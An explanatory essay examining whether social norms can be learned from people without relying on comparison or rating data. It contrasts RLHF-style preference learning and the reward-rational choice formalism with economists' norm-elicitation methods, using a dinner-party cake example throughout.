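# Can social norms be elicited from people without comparison or rating data?

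## Norms, preferences and the measurement objection

Social norms are the standards of conduct that members of a group commonly believe apply in a given situation, such as waiting your turn in a queue or keeping your voice down in a library. They have become a subject in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act in accordance with human values, because of a dispute about how to represent those values. Alignment researchers mostly represent values as preferences. They ask people which of two outputs is better, fit a mathematical function to the answers, and train the system to score well on that function. Critics propose that AI systems should follow shared standards of conduct instead.

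Nobody can observe a norm directly. To learn a group's norms, a developer has to ask people, read what they have written down, or watch whom they punish, and the results seem to be choices between options or ratings on a scale. Preference learning already uses both, so according to the measurement objection, data about norms add nothing to it. Whether that is right depends on some distinctions that people blur in everyday talk, which a small example can separate.

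### A guest and the last slice of cake

Eight friends have finished dinner and one slice of cake is left. In Germany, people who eat together often leave the last piece untouched, and the usual explanation, according to the University of Konstanz's *Individual and Collective Appetite*, is "a matter of good manners". Suppose these friends have the same rule, and someone asks one of them four questions.

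| Question | Her answer | What the answer reports |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you like it?" | "Yes, very much." | A preference: a person's ranking of one option above another, in some stated or unstated respect |
| "Is it all right to take it?" | "Yes, if you offer it round first." | A personal normative belief: what a person thinks ought to be done, whatever others think |
| "What would most people here say?" | "Leave it." | A normative expectation: what a person believes others think ought to be done |
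| "What do people here usually do?" | "They leave it, apart from the host's brother." | An empirical expectation: what a person believes others in fact do |

The three kinds of belief come from *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014), which examines why parents in some communities marry off their daughters as children. A father may think early marriage is right. He may not think so himself but believe that his neighbours would condemn a family that waited. Or he may only have noticed that every other family does it. A campaign that changes his own opinion will do little good if his neighbours are the reason he does it.

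The guest's answers can vary independently. Someone who is full and thinks the rule silly would answer the first three questions with no, yes and no. A hungry guest with strict parents, dining among students who finish everything, would answer yes, no and yes. Everyone at the table might even privately think it fine to take the slice but wrongly believe that the others would mind, and so leave it uneaten. Social scientists call this mistaken belief about what others think pluralistic ignorance.

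The third question seems to predict what happens to the cake better than the second. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, reports that many studies in social psychology fail to find a correlation between people's own normative beliefs and their behaviour, whereas studies regularly find one between behaviour and what people think their group believes. The second question is also ambiguous, because the guest may hear it either as a request for her own opinion or as a question about the rules of the house. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental methods*, a review of how economists measure norms, warn that asking what is "fair", what people "should do" or what is "appropriate" shapes the responses, and therefore the norm that the researcher identifies.

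The definition of a social norm used above is close to the working definition of Charness and colleagues. Bicchieri and colleagues set a stricter test. They count a practice as a social norm only if people hold both the empirical and the normative expectation, and prefer to follow the practice on condition that both are in place. An untouched slice does not pass this test by itself. Everyone may be full, or each guest may think it greedy to take the last of anything, whatever the others think, which Bicchieri and colleagues would call a moral rule. A record of what people chose does not show which of these explanations is true.

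The defender of preferences is partly right about the stricter definition, since it includes a preference. But that preference depends on what the person believes other people think. If the guest learns that this household takes leftovers as an insult, she will reach for the cake, although she likes it no more than before.

A guest who declines the last slice of cake may take one when there are two. Her choices look inconsistent if the options are just "a slice" and "no slice", but they are consistent if "taking the last slice" counts as a separate option. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, allowed for such cases when he wrote that preferences may be sensitive to the process of choosing, including who chooses. On that reading, the guest has preferences about good manners as well as cake. "Her preference" can therefore mean her liking for cake or her ranking of the options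 with everything taken into account, and anyone who says that norms reduce to preferences needs to explain which they mean.

### How preference learning works

In preference learning, developers fit a reward or utility function to human responses and use it to train an AI system. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a language model that can already write fluent text.

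Suppose a user tells a chatbot that one slice of cake is left at a dinner party and asks whether to take it. The model generates two replies. Reply A is to go ahead and enjoy it, and reply B is to offer it round first. An annotator whom the developer pays to judge outputs picks B, and the developer stores the user's message, both replies and the pick. Records of which of two or more options a respondent picked are called comparison data, and a set contains many thousands of them.

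The next step turns picks into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a numerical score *r*, and that the chance of an annotator's picking B over A depends on the two scores in this way:

$$P(B \text{ over } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(B) - r(A))}}$$

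If the scores are equal, the chance of choosing B is 50 per cent. It is about 73 per cent if B leads by one point and about 88 per cent if B leads by two. The formula is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes Boltzmann rationality as the most common model of noisily rational choice in machine learning and alignment. Under this model, people pick the better option more often than the worse one, and their remaining picks are attributed to noise.

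Nobody knows the scores in advance, so the developer trains a second neural network, the reward model, to produce them. It takes a message and a reply and returns a single number. Training adjusts the network so that the picks in the data become as probable as possible under the formula, which comes to minimising the average of

$$-\log P(\text{chosen reply over rejected reply})$$

over all the records. The finished reward model can score any reply, including replies that no annotator ever saw. The developer then lets the chatbot write replies, has the reward model score them, and adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot from drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model is least reliable on text unlike the text it learned from. A variant called direct preference optimisation leaves out the separate reward model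 and adjusts the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, still on the assumption that the formula describes how people pick.

Some developers instead collect rating data, in which a respondent scores a single option on a scale. A comparison shows that a respondent prefers reply B to reply A, but not whether either reply is good. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same limitation, because adding ten to every score leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. A rating does record how good the respondent considers an option. Charness and colleagues point out that, when asked about norms, a respondent who evaluates one action by itself can mark it as positively right or positively wrong. However, annotators may use the scale differently, so one may give a five where another would give a seven for the same judgment.

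Comparisons rank options but don't supply a zero point separating acceptable from unacceptable, and this matters more for norms than for tastes. A guest wondering about the last slice needs to know whether taking it is acceptable, which she can't learn from hearing that it is better than doing something ruder. A developer can set a zero point by including a reference option in the comparisons, such as leaving the slice alone, but someone still has to decide that the reference option is acceptable.

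Whichever format the developer uses, the stored record contains a message, one or more replies and the annotator's response. It doesn't include the question the annotator was answering unless the developer adds it. She may have picked B because she would enjoy reading it more, because she thinks it is better advice, or because she thinks most hosts would approve of it.

### Standards in place of preferences

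Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton object to the whole outlook behind this procedure, which they call preferentist. On this view, people's behaviour approximately maximises their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, and aligning an AI system means satisfying one person's preferences or, for many people, their preferences in aggregate. The outlook seems to be common. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in, at the risk of reducing complex concepts to binary choices. Their survey builds on the critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and shares its perspective, though they did the count themselves.

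Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward-based methods for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know well enough how to trade quality against cost, but they object to broader uses. Preferences change over time and across contexts, and they depend on what other people want and on the norms of one's circle. People also construct preferences from values and reasons, so a system aligned with preferences alone is aligned with a by-product of those values and reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may accurately measure enjoyment, but they do not show what the same users would say after considering the law and the writers. The developer could easily mistake enjoyment for a judgment that generating the stories is acceptable.

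Instead of preferences, they propose that an AI system should meet the normative standards appropriate to its social role, and that its stakeholders should negotiate and agree on those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which they sketch as including not presuming to know what the user wants, leaving hard choices to the user, and refusing to harm third parties. If the stakeholders have not actually agreed, developers could work from standards the stakeholders would hypothetically agree to.

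The arguments for this are largely practical. A limited set of constraints should be easier to learn than everyone's preferences. People can debate a standard without debating every detail of how a developer trains the system, and they will probably agree on standards sooner than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make these arguments in a philosophical review and ran no experiment to test them.

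A standard reached in this way need not be a social norm as defined above. Before chatbots existed, no group shared beliefs about how a chatbot should behave. For some roles, then, there would be no norm yet to elicit, and the developer would have to help people make one.

More surprisingly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that methods like RLHF already align AI systems with role-specific norms, although the methods' inventors describe them as alignment with human preferences. Developers usually ask annotators whether an output is helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they would want for themselves as users. The annotators answer with what the paper calls a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment, which means they judge whether the output is good as, say, helpful advice, not whether it is good in every respect or good for them. The annotator who picked reply B may dislike cake and dinner parties, because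 she was judging the two replies against a standard. If her choice expresses a preference at all, that preference derives from the standard. The system is supposed to learn the standard, and "preferences merely serve as data", as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put it.

This is a convincing description of what annotators do, but it is open to the measurement objection. If pairwise choices already reflect the standards, developers have been learning norms all along from comparison data, using the Bradley-Terry formula and a reward model. An objector can accept the whole account and still ask what a norm-based approach would change apart from the label.

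Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that once a developer knows a pick expresses a judgment about harm, it matters whom they ask and how they combine the answers. Counting every vote equally may be reasonable for enjoyment. For harmfulness, they suggest selecting the annotators whom the harm would affect most or, when annotators disagree sharply, even giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. These suggestions address how to gather and weigh the picks, but the objection is about what information the picks contain.

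### The objection, step by step

Written out as an argument, the measurement objection looks like this:

1. A developer can learn a group's norms only from human responses: answers to surveys and to vignettes (short descriptions of a situation that respondents judge), written rules, and records of sanctions, meaning the punishments and expressions of disapproval that follow conduct seen as breaking a norm.
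2. Every such response has the form of a choice or a rating.
3. What such a response reports is a preference.
4. Ordinary preference learning can extract all that the response carries.
5. Therefore data about norms add nothing to preference learning.

Premise 2 is the format claim, premise 3 the content claim and premise 4 the pipeline claim. They need separate treatment because evidence that supports one often does not support the next.

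The format claim has a good deal going for it. Economists who set out to measure norms do collect yes-or-no answers and ratings on four-point scales, as the review by Charness and colleagues makes plain. Written rules fit less comfortably. If the guest writes "Offer it round before you take it", she has composed a sentence, and to call this a choice one has to say that she picked it from all the sentences she could have written. (One formalism in alignment research treats human feedback of every kind in just this way.)

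The response format of a questionnaire reveals little about what its items measure. *Nurses’ Attitudes and Clinical Judgment on Skin Disinfection Before Subcutaneous Injection* used the same six-point agreement scale for four statements: that nurses should always disinfect the skin before a subcutaneous injection, that most nurses around the respondent think so, that most of them actually do it, and that colleagues would probably notice and reprimand the respondent for not doing it. The last three are about other people, so they can be false in a way that "I would like the cake" cannot. One can check whether most people at the table would say "leave it" by asking them.

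The same study partly supports the objection, however. The four answers were correlated enough for the researchers to treat them as one scale, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how far the items on a scale agree) of 0.71. If the four items vary about equally, this implies an average correlation of roughly 0.4 between any two of them. A nurse's own view is therefore a loose guide to what she will say about her colleagues.

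The plausibility of the pipeline claim depends on what "ordinary" covers. The Bradley-Terry formula can be fitted to people's picks whatever question they answer. If a developer asks every annotator which reply most people at the table would find more appropriate, the result will be a reward model of normative expectations. The claim is therefore easy to grant if "ordinary preference learning" means only the formula and the training procedure. It is much harder to grant if the phrase includes common habits, such as pooling responses without recording the question or using comparisons that have no zero point. For example, if the guest's first three answers are pooled without their questions, they amount to two votes for taking the slice and one against, and the formula can account for the odd one out only as noise.

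The argument depends less on the content claim than it seems to. Premises 2 and 4 would yield the conclusion without it. The content claim supports premise 4, because if all the responses report preferences, a method built for preferences should lose nothing. Someone could therefore concede that answers about norms report beliefs about other people and still hold that the usual method can learn those beliefs. "Add nothing" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that questions about norms bring in no new information or that they require no new training method. Refuting the content claim would show that these questions bring in information that questions about preferences leave out, but the pipeline claim would also have to be refuted to show that developers need a different training method.

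The main responses to the argument differ in which of its claims they accept. Researchers who treat all feedback as choice defend the format claim, and with it a good part of the objection. Experimental economists and philosophers who measure norms mostly accept the format claim but deny the content claim, arguing that their questions ask what others think or do. Other researchers collect rules of thumb, which are one-sentence statements by respondents of what is or is not acceptable in a kind of situation. They deny the format claim because the respondent supplies the words. Those who bring groups together to agree on rules for AI also deny it, and they have a case against the pipeline claim as well, because a developer can put such rules into training as text. Codified norms, such as laws, professional codes and platform policies, provide a more direct reason to deny the format claim, because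 the text existed before any developer thought of eliciting a response. Researchers who infer norms from sanctions deny the content claim, because a fine or a cold look can show what a group enforces even when the person who imposes it would rather have let the matter go.

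## The case that every response is a choice

The most developed version of the format claim comes from robotics. Researchers there were inferring what people want from their demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions, and even the shove a person gives a robot arm that comes too close. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a single way to interpret all of these. They argued that in each case the person chooses from a set of things she could have done, and tends to choose one that corresponds to better behaviour by the robot.

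People often make choices without being shown a list of options. A woman who presses a robot's off switch, for example, could have left the robot running. Jeon and colleagues even count a row of shoes lined up by the front door as evidence of what people want, since someone must have taken the trouble to arrange them. A reductionist about norms, meaning someone who accepts the measurement objection, can go a little further and treat survey answers, written rules and punishments as choices too.

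### Options, groundings and probabilities

To use the formalism, a developer has to supply a choice set *C* and a grounding function ψ. The choice set contains the options that the person had. It is explicit if she saw the options and implicit if the developer has to work out what they were. The grounding function maps each option to robot behaviour. This is necessary because the reward function *r* scores only trajectories, which are complete courses of behaviour. It can't score the sentence "Do not go over the water", for example, but it can score the routes a robot could take while obeying it. For a chatbot, a reply can serve as the trajectory.

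The probability that the person picks option *c\** is then

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. The rationality parameter β represents how reliably the person picks the better option. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, the formula describes her while assuming as little else as possible. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

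Suppose one option has a reward of 1, the other 0, and β is 1. The chance of picking the better option is *e*/(*e* + 1), or 2.718/3.718, about 73 per cent. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same figure for a one-point lead, because it is the two-option case with β set to 1. With β at 3 the chance rises to about 95 per cent, and with β at 0 the person picks at random.

The developer wants to reason in the other direction, from the pick to the reward. Bayes' rule allows this:

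$$P(r \mid c^*) \propto P(c^* \mid r, C)\, P(r)$$

Here *P(r)* is how plausible the developer found a reward function before seeing the pick. Suppose the developer considers two hypotheses equally likely: reply B is worth 1 and reply A is worth 0, or the reverse. The probability of the first hypothesis rises to 73 per cent after one annotator picks B, and to 88 per cent after a second annotator independently does the same.

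Each new response multiplies the result by one more factor of this kind. The responses can be of different types, each with its own choice set, grounding and β, so a comparison, an instruction and a press of the off switch can all go into one calculation about one reward function. This makes the formalism attractive to the reductionist, because if a statement about norms supplies just another factor, the developer can include it in the same calculation.

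### Comparisons, instructions, switches and praise

A comparison fits the scheme directly because the choice set is the two trajectories on the screen, and each option stands for itself. If the person is perfectly rational, their choice rules out every reward function that ranks the rejected trajectory higher.

Switching a robot off takes more interpretation. The person can press the button or do nothing. Doing nothing maps to the trajectory the robot was going to follow. Pressing the button maps to the same trajectory up to that moment, after which the robot stands still. A press can therefore be read as a comparison in which the person prefers the robot standing still to carrying on.

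For language, the choice set is all the instructions the person might have given in that setting, and each instruction grounds to the trajectories consistent with it, all equally likely. For example, a robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water." But a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so, and the formula makes that reading less likely because it compares her instruction with the others she could have given. Jeon and colleagues point out that their treatment is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners work out what speakers mean.

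Reward and punishment might seem to need no interpretation at all, because a trainer who presses +1 or −1 appears to be handing over the reward directly. However, Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore ground +1 to what the robot did and −1 to what the trainer had expected it to do:

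$$P(+1 \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\text{actual})}}{e^{\beta\, r(\text{actual})} + e^{\beta\, r(\text{expected})}}$$

A punishment then means that the expected behaviour would have been better. Nobody needs to have seen that behaviour, but the developer has to know or guess what it was.

Researchers still use the scheme. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, models demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops as reward-rational choices. Jeon and colleagues expected the scheme to cover many types of feedback, but not all. Their examples concern robots, so the reductionist has to extend it to norms.

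### A rating, a rule and a frown

Suppose a developer asks the dinner guest to rate "taking the last slice without asking" on a four-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. The choice set is clearly the four points, but the grounding is harder to specify. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) express ratings in the formalism by grounding every possible rating of a trajectory to that same trajectory. Under the choice formula, all four points then have the same reward, so each has a probability of 25 per cent whatever the reward function is, and the developer learns nothing from the answer. Metz and colleagues train the reward model to predict the rating itself instead of using the choice formula, minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

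The reductionist can repair this by borrowing from the treatment of punishment. On a two-point scale, "appropriate" would map to taking the slice and "inappropriate" to what the guest would have expected, such as leaving it. If leaving it has reward 1 and taking it has reward 0, she will answer "inappropriate" about 73 per cent of the time. A longer scale needs more reference points, with each answer placing the action between two of them. The repair also adds the zero point that plain comparisons lack, since anything below the expected conduct counts as inappropriate. But the developer has to bring in that expectation from outside, and it is most of what a question about norms was meant to find out.

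A written rule is easier to treat as a choice, because Jeon and colleagues have already dealt with instructions. If the guest writes "Offer it round before you take it", her choice set is the rules she might have written, including the stricter "Never take the last slice". Her rule allows either leaving the slice or offering it round before taking it, while the stricter rule allows only leaving it.

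Suppose a household may be either strict or relaxed. In the strict one, leaving the slice has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0. In the relaxed one, offering it round and then taking it has the reward of 1. Her rule, the milder of two, averages 0.5 in both households, while the stricter rule averages 1 in the strict household and 0 in the relaxed one. If β is 1 and she can choose only between these two rules, she writes the milder one about 38 per cent of the time in the strict household and 62 per cent of the time in the relaxed one. A developer who started with even odds should now put the chance that the household is relaxed at about 62 per cent, whereas a literal reading of her rule would have left the odds even. So it isn't absurd to call a written rule a choice, and doing so can even extract information that a literal reading misses.

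The difficulty is the size of the choice set. Summing over two rules is easy, but the guest could have written any sentence. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the same problem for demonstrations and many other kinds of feedback, which on a naive reading require a very large and possibly infinite choice set. Developers have to approximate the set, and the result depends on which alternatives they include.

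For sanctions, suppose the host's brother takes the slice and the host frowns at him, though she could have let it pass. Her frown grounds to the conduct she expected and her silence to what he actually did, as with −1 and +1. With the same rewards as before, she frowns about 73 per cent of the time. Her silence would also be evidence that taking the slice was acceptable.

This extension adds an assumption. Jeon and colleagues' trainer punishes the robot for the robot's own behaviour, whereas the host is punishing her brother. The developer has to suppose that one reward function ranks both his conduct and that of an AI system advising the next guest. Frowning also costs the host something, because it may spoil the evening, and the simple version leaves that cost out. (Other researchers infer rules from punishment without treating it as a choice between trajectories.)

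### Training on several kinds of feedback

Training a system on different kinds of responses is a separate task from writing down a probability for each kind. Metz and colleagues tried it with six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. In this study, a description assigns a value to a type of situation and action instead of judging one episode, so it resembles a general rule a little more than the other kinds do.

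The researchers generated all the feedback by computer, without human participants. They first trained expert agents on ten standard tasks, including simulated walking, a robot-arm task and highway driving. They used each task's true reward to produce the ratings, comparisons and descriptions, and took the demonstrations and corrections from the expert agents. Each dataset held 10,000 items. They trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, then used those models to train new agents.

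All six kinds of feedback worked to some extent. On three of the tasks, agents trained on some kinds matched the experts. On other tasks, such as swimming, they did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally gave the best results, and comparisons of episodes, the usual format in RLHF, had no special advantage. When the researchers added noise, the reward models learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those learned from descriptions. Averaging the scores of all six reward models matched the best single kind of feedback in one running task, but in a walking task it did only as well as the average kind, or worse.

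These results ease a practical worry for the reductionist, because they show that developers can train a reward model on quite different formats, not only pairwise picks. They offer less support for the claim that every response is a choice in the formal sense. Metz and colleagues fitted ratings and descriptions by squared error, and they turned demonstrations into comparisons with random behaviour rather than with everything the expert might have done. *MAVRL* (2026), which also learns from several kinds of feedback, simulates comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula but models stops differently, based on how much regret has built up.

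The simulation also drew all the feedback for a given task from the same true reward, either directly or through an expert trained on it. Whether feedback about norms has a single source like this is in dispute. A guest who says what she would like and then what the others would say may be reporting on two different things. Metz and colleagues did not set out to test that case, and their design could not have tested it.

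### Moral improvement without an ideal

Knowing that one reply is less bad than another seems far from knowing what is right. In *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, a draft of an article that *Philosophy & Technology* published in 2026, the philosopher Cameron Pattison (2025) argues that this is a strength of comparisons. Someone who grants that developers can turn every response into comparisons might still see it as a defect that makes comparisons too limited a basis for morals.

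Pattison draws on a dispute in political philosophy. Ideal theorists, following John Rawls, hold that we must work out what a perfectly just society would be like before we can use it to guide reform. Non-ideal theorists such as Amartya Sen reply that we can recognise and reduce injustices without doing this. Pattison classes RLHF with the non-ideal approach, because annotators say which of two outputs is less harmful and developers then correct failures, without anyone first defining a perfectly just chatbot.

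He makes two arguments against putting the ideal first. The first is that a step towards the ideal can make things worse. For example, race would be irrelevant to a job application in a just world. But if developers remove race from a model's data now, postcodes and names can still stand in for it, and the developers may be unable to see and correct the unfairness that remains. The second argument is that the ideal is unnecessary. If we choose our ideal by asking which society best realises certain basic values, we could use those values to compare actual societies directly. In the published article, Pattison concludes that preference-based alignment has a robust normative foundation, and that its measurable improvements count against the priority of ideal theory.

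This is a good answer to the charge that RLHF needs a theory of justice before it can begin, provided that training has reduced harm. It is a weaker answer to the measurement objection, because one can do without ideals and still want norms. A house rule about cake doesn't describe a perfect society, and neither do the role-specific standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate. Pattison's own evidence of non-ideal practice includes AI companies' lists of forbidden outputs, such as hate speech and calls to violence. Those lists are codified norms that set limits, whereas a comparison would only rank two replies.

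### What the developer has to assume

A developer who reads responses as choices has to know what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines cases in which a person chooses from a different set of options than the robot's designers assumed. The mistake is easy to detect if the person does something outside the assumed set. But suppose the host's employer is at the table when her brother takes the slice, so she can't frown. Silence is in both her actual set and the assumed one, so the developer doesn't notice the mistake and records her silence as approval.

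The grounding also has to be right. The host may have frowned because her brother took the slice, because he didn't offer it round, or because he used his fingers, and each reason implies different expected conduct. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a wrong default value of β can lead to poor inferences about the reward, but that a β learned from data can approximate many systematic biases in how people choose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes criticisms of the choice model and reviews several alternatives. The reductionist can fairly say that all these problems also affect preference data and are no worse for norms.

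The remaining assumption is more troublesome for norms. It is that the respondent answers so as to raise what Jeon and colleagues call the intended reward, meaning what people want the robot to optimise. Suppose the guest thinks the rule about the last slice is silly and would like an AI assistant to tell people to help themselves. When the developer asks her what most people at the table would say, she truthfully answers "Leave it", which is not what she wants the assistant to tell people.

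If *r* is her own ranking, her answer grounds to the worse option. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β at 1, the formalism predicts that she will give this answer only about 27 per cent of the time. If she gives it every time, the best-fitting β is negative, which describes someone who tends to pick what is worse. Yet she has made no mistake, and her answer is what the developer asked for.

The reductionist replies that the developer has picked the wrong *r*. The question was about the table, so the reward should represent what the table accepts, and by that measure the guest chose well. This changes what the reward means but leaves the formula the same. Annotators routinely make this kind of judgment when they assess whether a reply is harmless instead of whether they enjoyed it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes one role for annotators as giving independent evidence about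 facts, including social facts. An annotator can give such evidence about a rule she dislikes.

The reply preserves the format claim but gives up the content claim, because the reward the developer now infers is no longer the guest's preference. The reductionist could try to tie the reward back to her preferences by saying that she prefers an honest answer to a dishonest one. She probably does, but that preference is about her own reports, whereas Jeon and colleagues define reward over the robot's behaviour. The developer also can't learn anything about cake from it without assuming that honest answers track what the table accepts. In either version, the developer has to know which question the guest was answering, since "Leave it" in reply to "What would you like?" would require a different *r*.

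## The case that questions about norms ask for something else

Economists and sociologists who measure norms don't object to calling it a choice when respondents tick boxes, guess numbers or hand out tokens. They reject the content claim, because a guest who answers that most people at the table would say "Leave it" is reporting a belief about seven other people.

Researchers can check such a belief by asking the people it is about, so economists usually pay respondents for correct answers. This payment is a large part of their argument that respondents are stating what they believe rather than what they wish were true.

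### Varying the situation

Sociologists used vignettes to study norms before economists did. The sociologist Peter Rossi developed the factorial vignette survey, in which the researcher lists the features of a situation that might matter and writes two or more versions of each. At the dinner, there might be one slice of cake left or two, the host may or may not have urged people to finish, the person reaching for the cake may be a guest or a relative, and he may or may not have offered it to the others. Combining these gives 16 vignettes. Each respondent rates a random selection, usually for a flat fee or no pay, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes the rating.

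Suppose offering the slice round raises the average rating by 0.9 points, while being a relative raises it by 0.1. Then the rule at this table is mostly about offering. The researcher can find the rule without respondents putting it into words, and some of them may never have noticed that they follow it.

The design controls the situation well, but the researcher still has to choose the question. If respondents are asked "How acceptable is this?", they are likely to give a personal normative belief, and a reductionist could say they are only rating what they would rather see people do. To elicit a normative expectation, the researcher can ask "How acceptable would most people here find it?" So a vignette survey counts against the content claim only if the researcher asks about other people, and even then researchers often have nothing to check the answers against.

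### Guessing what the others said

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, argue that empirical and normative expectations both influence whether we obey a norm. They measure normative expectations in two steps. First, participants read about a dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. They answer yes or no to whether the dictator should split the money about equally, and no payment depends on that answer. Then they guess how many of the others said yes, and they earn money if the guess is right. The researcher compares the share who said yes with the participants' guesses.

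Suppose a researcher privately asks the eight friends whether it is all right to take the last slice, and six of them, including our guest, say yes. Our guest then guesses that only two of the other seven agreed with her, when five did, so she loses her bonus. The researcher could not have discovered this mistaken belief by watching whether anyone took the slice. If the other friends guess as badly, this is a case of pluralistic ignorance.

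What the norm is in that case is debatable. Charness and colleagues write that the second step would not elicit an accurate norm when people misread each other. One could also say that the friends do have a norm against taking the slice, which will last until they compare their views. The definition of a norm as a commonly believed standard seems to favour the second description.

The unpaid first step is a weak point. In *Measuring Norms*, Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022) examined the threat from social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. If the friends all give the polite answer in the first step, and each expects the others to do so, the winning guess in the second step is a guess about polite answers. Charness and colleagues report that the measured effect was relatively small and not statistically significant. The bias is a threat only if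 people have a reason to misreport and are shrewd enough to realise that others have the same reason.

A reductionist should be more interested in another bias, the false consensus effect, in which people assume that others think as they do. A guest who assumes the other guests share her opinion reports that opinion twice, and there is some evidence that the two-step method is vulnerable to this.

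### Paid to agree

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, removed the first step altogether. Their coordination-game method, which pays respondents for giving the same appropriateness rating as most others, works like this:

1. Respondents read a description of a situation and of every action open to the person in it.
2. They rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate.
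3. The researcher draws one situation and one action at random and finds the most common rating for it.
4. Everyone who gave that rating receives a bonus, which was $5 or $10 in the original study.
5. The researcher converts the ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and averages them for each action.

Krupka and Weber left out a neutral rating because respondents could have used it to match each other without thinking about the norm. They settled on four ratings as a compromise, since fewer would have hidden differences of degree and more would have made matching too hard. The break between the two middle ratings also serves as a zero point.

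Suppose a guest would happily take the last slice of cake and thinks there is nothing wrong with it. Her own rating would be "somewhat appropriate", but she knows her friends and sees an 80 per cent chance that the most common rating will be "somewhat inappropriate", against 10 per cent for her own. If the method pays €5 for matching the most common rating, she can expect €4 on average from answering "somewhat inappropriate" and 50 cents from giving her own rating. She therefore does better by reporting that taking the slice is inappropriate, even though she disagrees.

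A reductionist can point out that she has still made a choice, which reveals a preference for €4 over 50 cents, but the researcher assumed that preference from the start. People's choices depend on what they want and on what they think will follow from each option. In preference learning, researchers infer what annotators want, usually by assuming that they understand the options, whereas in the coordination game, researchers infer what respondents believe by assuming that they want money.

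Krupka and Weber also set out how the two fit together. They suppose that a person's utility from an action *a* is

$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma N(a)$$

where *π(a)* is the money the action brings and *V* is the value the person places on it. *N(a)* is the group's rating of the action, between −1 and 1, and *γ* is how much this person cares about complying. Suppose the slice is worth 1 to each of two guests, the table rates taking it at −0.5, and it rates leaving it at 0.5. A guest with a *γ* of 0.2 gets 0.9 from taking the slice and 0.1 from leaving it, so she takes it. A guest with a *γ* of 3 gets −0.5 and 1.5, so he leaves it. They rank the options in opposite ways and can still agree completely about *N*.

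In this model, the norm is an input to the preference, though a reductionist may see the preference as support for their view. One can measure the norm by asking people who never face the decision. Krupka and Weber did so with 199 respondents. Some read about a standard dictator game, in which the dictator starts with $10 and the other person with nothing. The rest read about a version in which both start with $5 and the dictator may give or take. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions.

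| Final amounts (dictator, other) | Average rating when the dictator gives | Average rating when the dictator starts from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

In the ratings, ending up with $6 is mildly appropriate for a dictator who gave away $4 and mildly inappropriate for one who took $1. When other students played the two games for real money, more of them chose the even split in the version with taking, as predicted from the ratings. Krupka and Weber estimated that their players would give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate. The difference between the games can't be explained by a theory in which people care only about the final amounts. It can be explained by one in which they care how those amounts are reached, but that theory has to specify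 which ways of reaching them matter, and the ratings provide that information.

The wording of the question affects the ratings too. Veselý (2015), in *Elicitation of normative and fairness judgments*, had 270 students in the Czech Republic rate offers in an ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide $10 and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Each student rated every offer for social appropriateness and for fairness, on scales from 1 to 4, giving the rating they thought would be most common. The two sets of ratings were close for offers up to half, but above that the fairness ratings were lower. An $8 offer averaged about 2.8 for appropriateness and about 1.9 for fairness, and a $10 offer averaged about 2.5 and 1.5. People seem to regard excessive generosity as unfair to the giver, but not as bad behavior.

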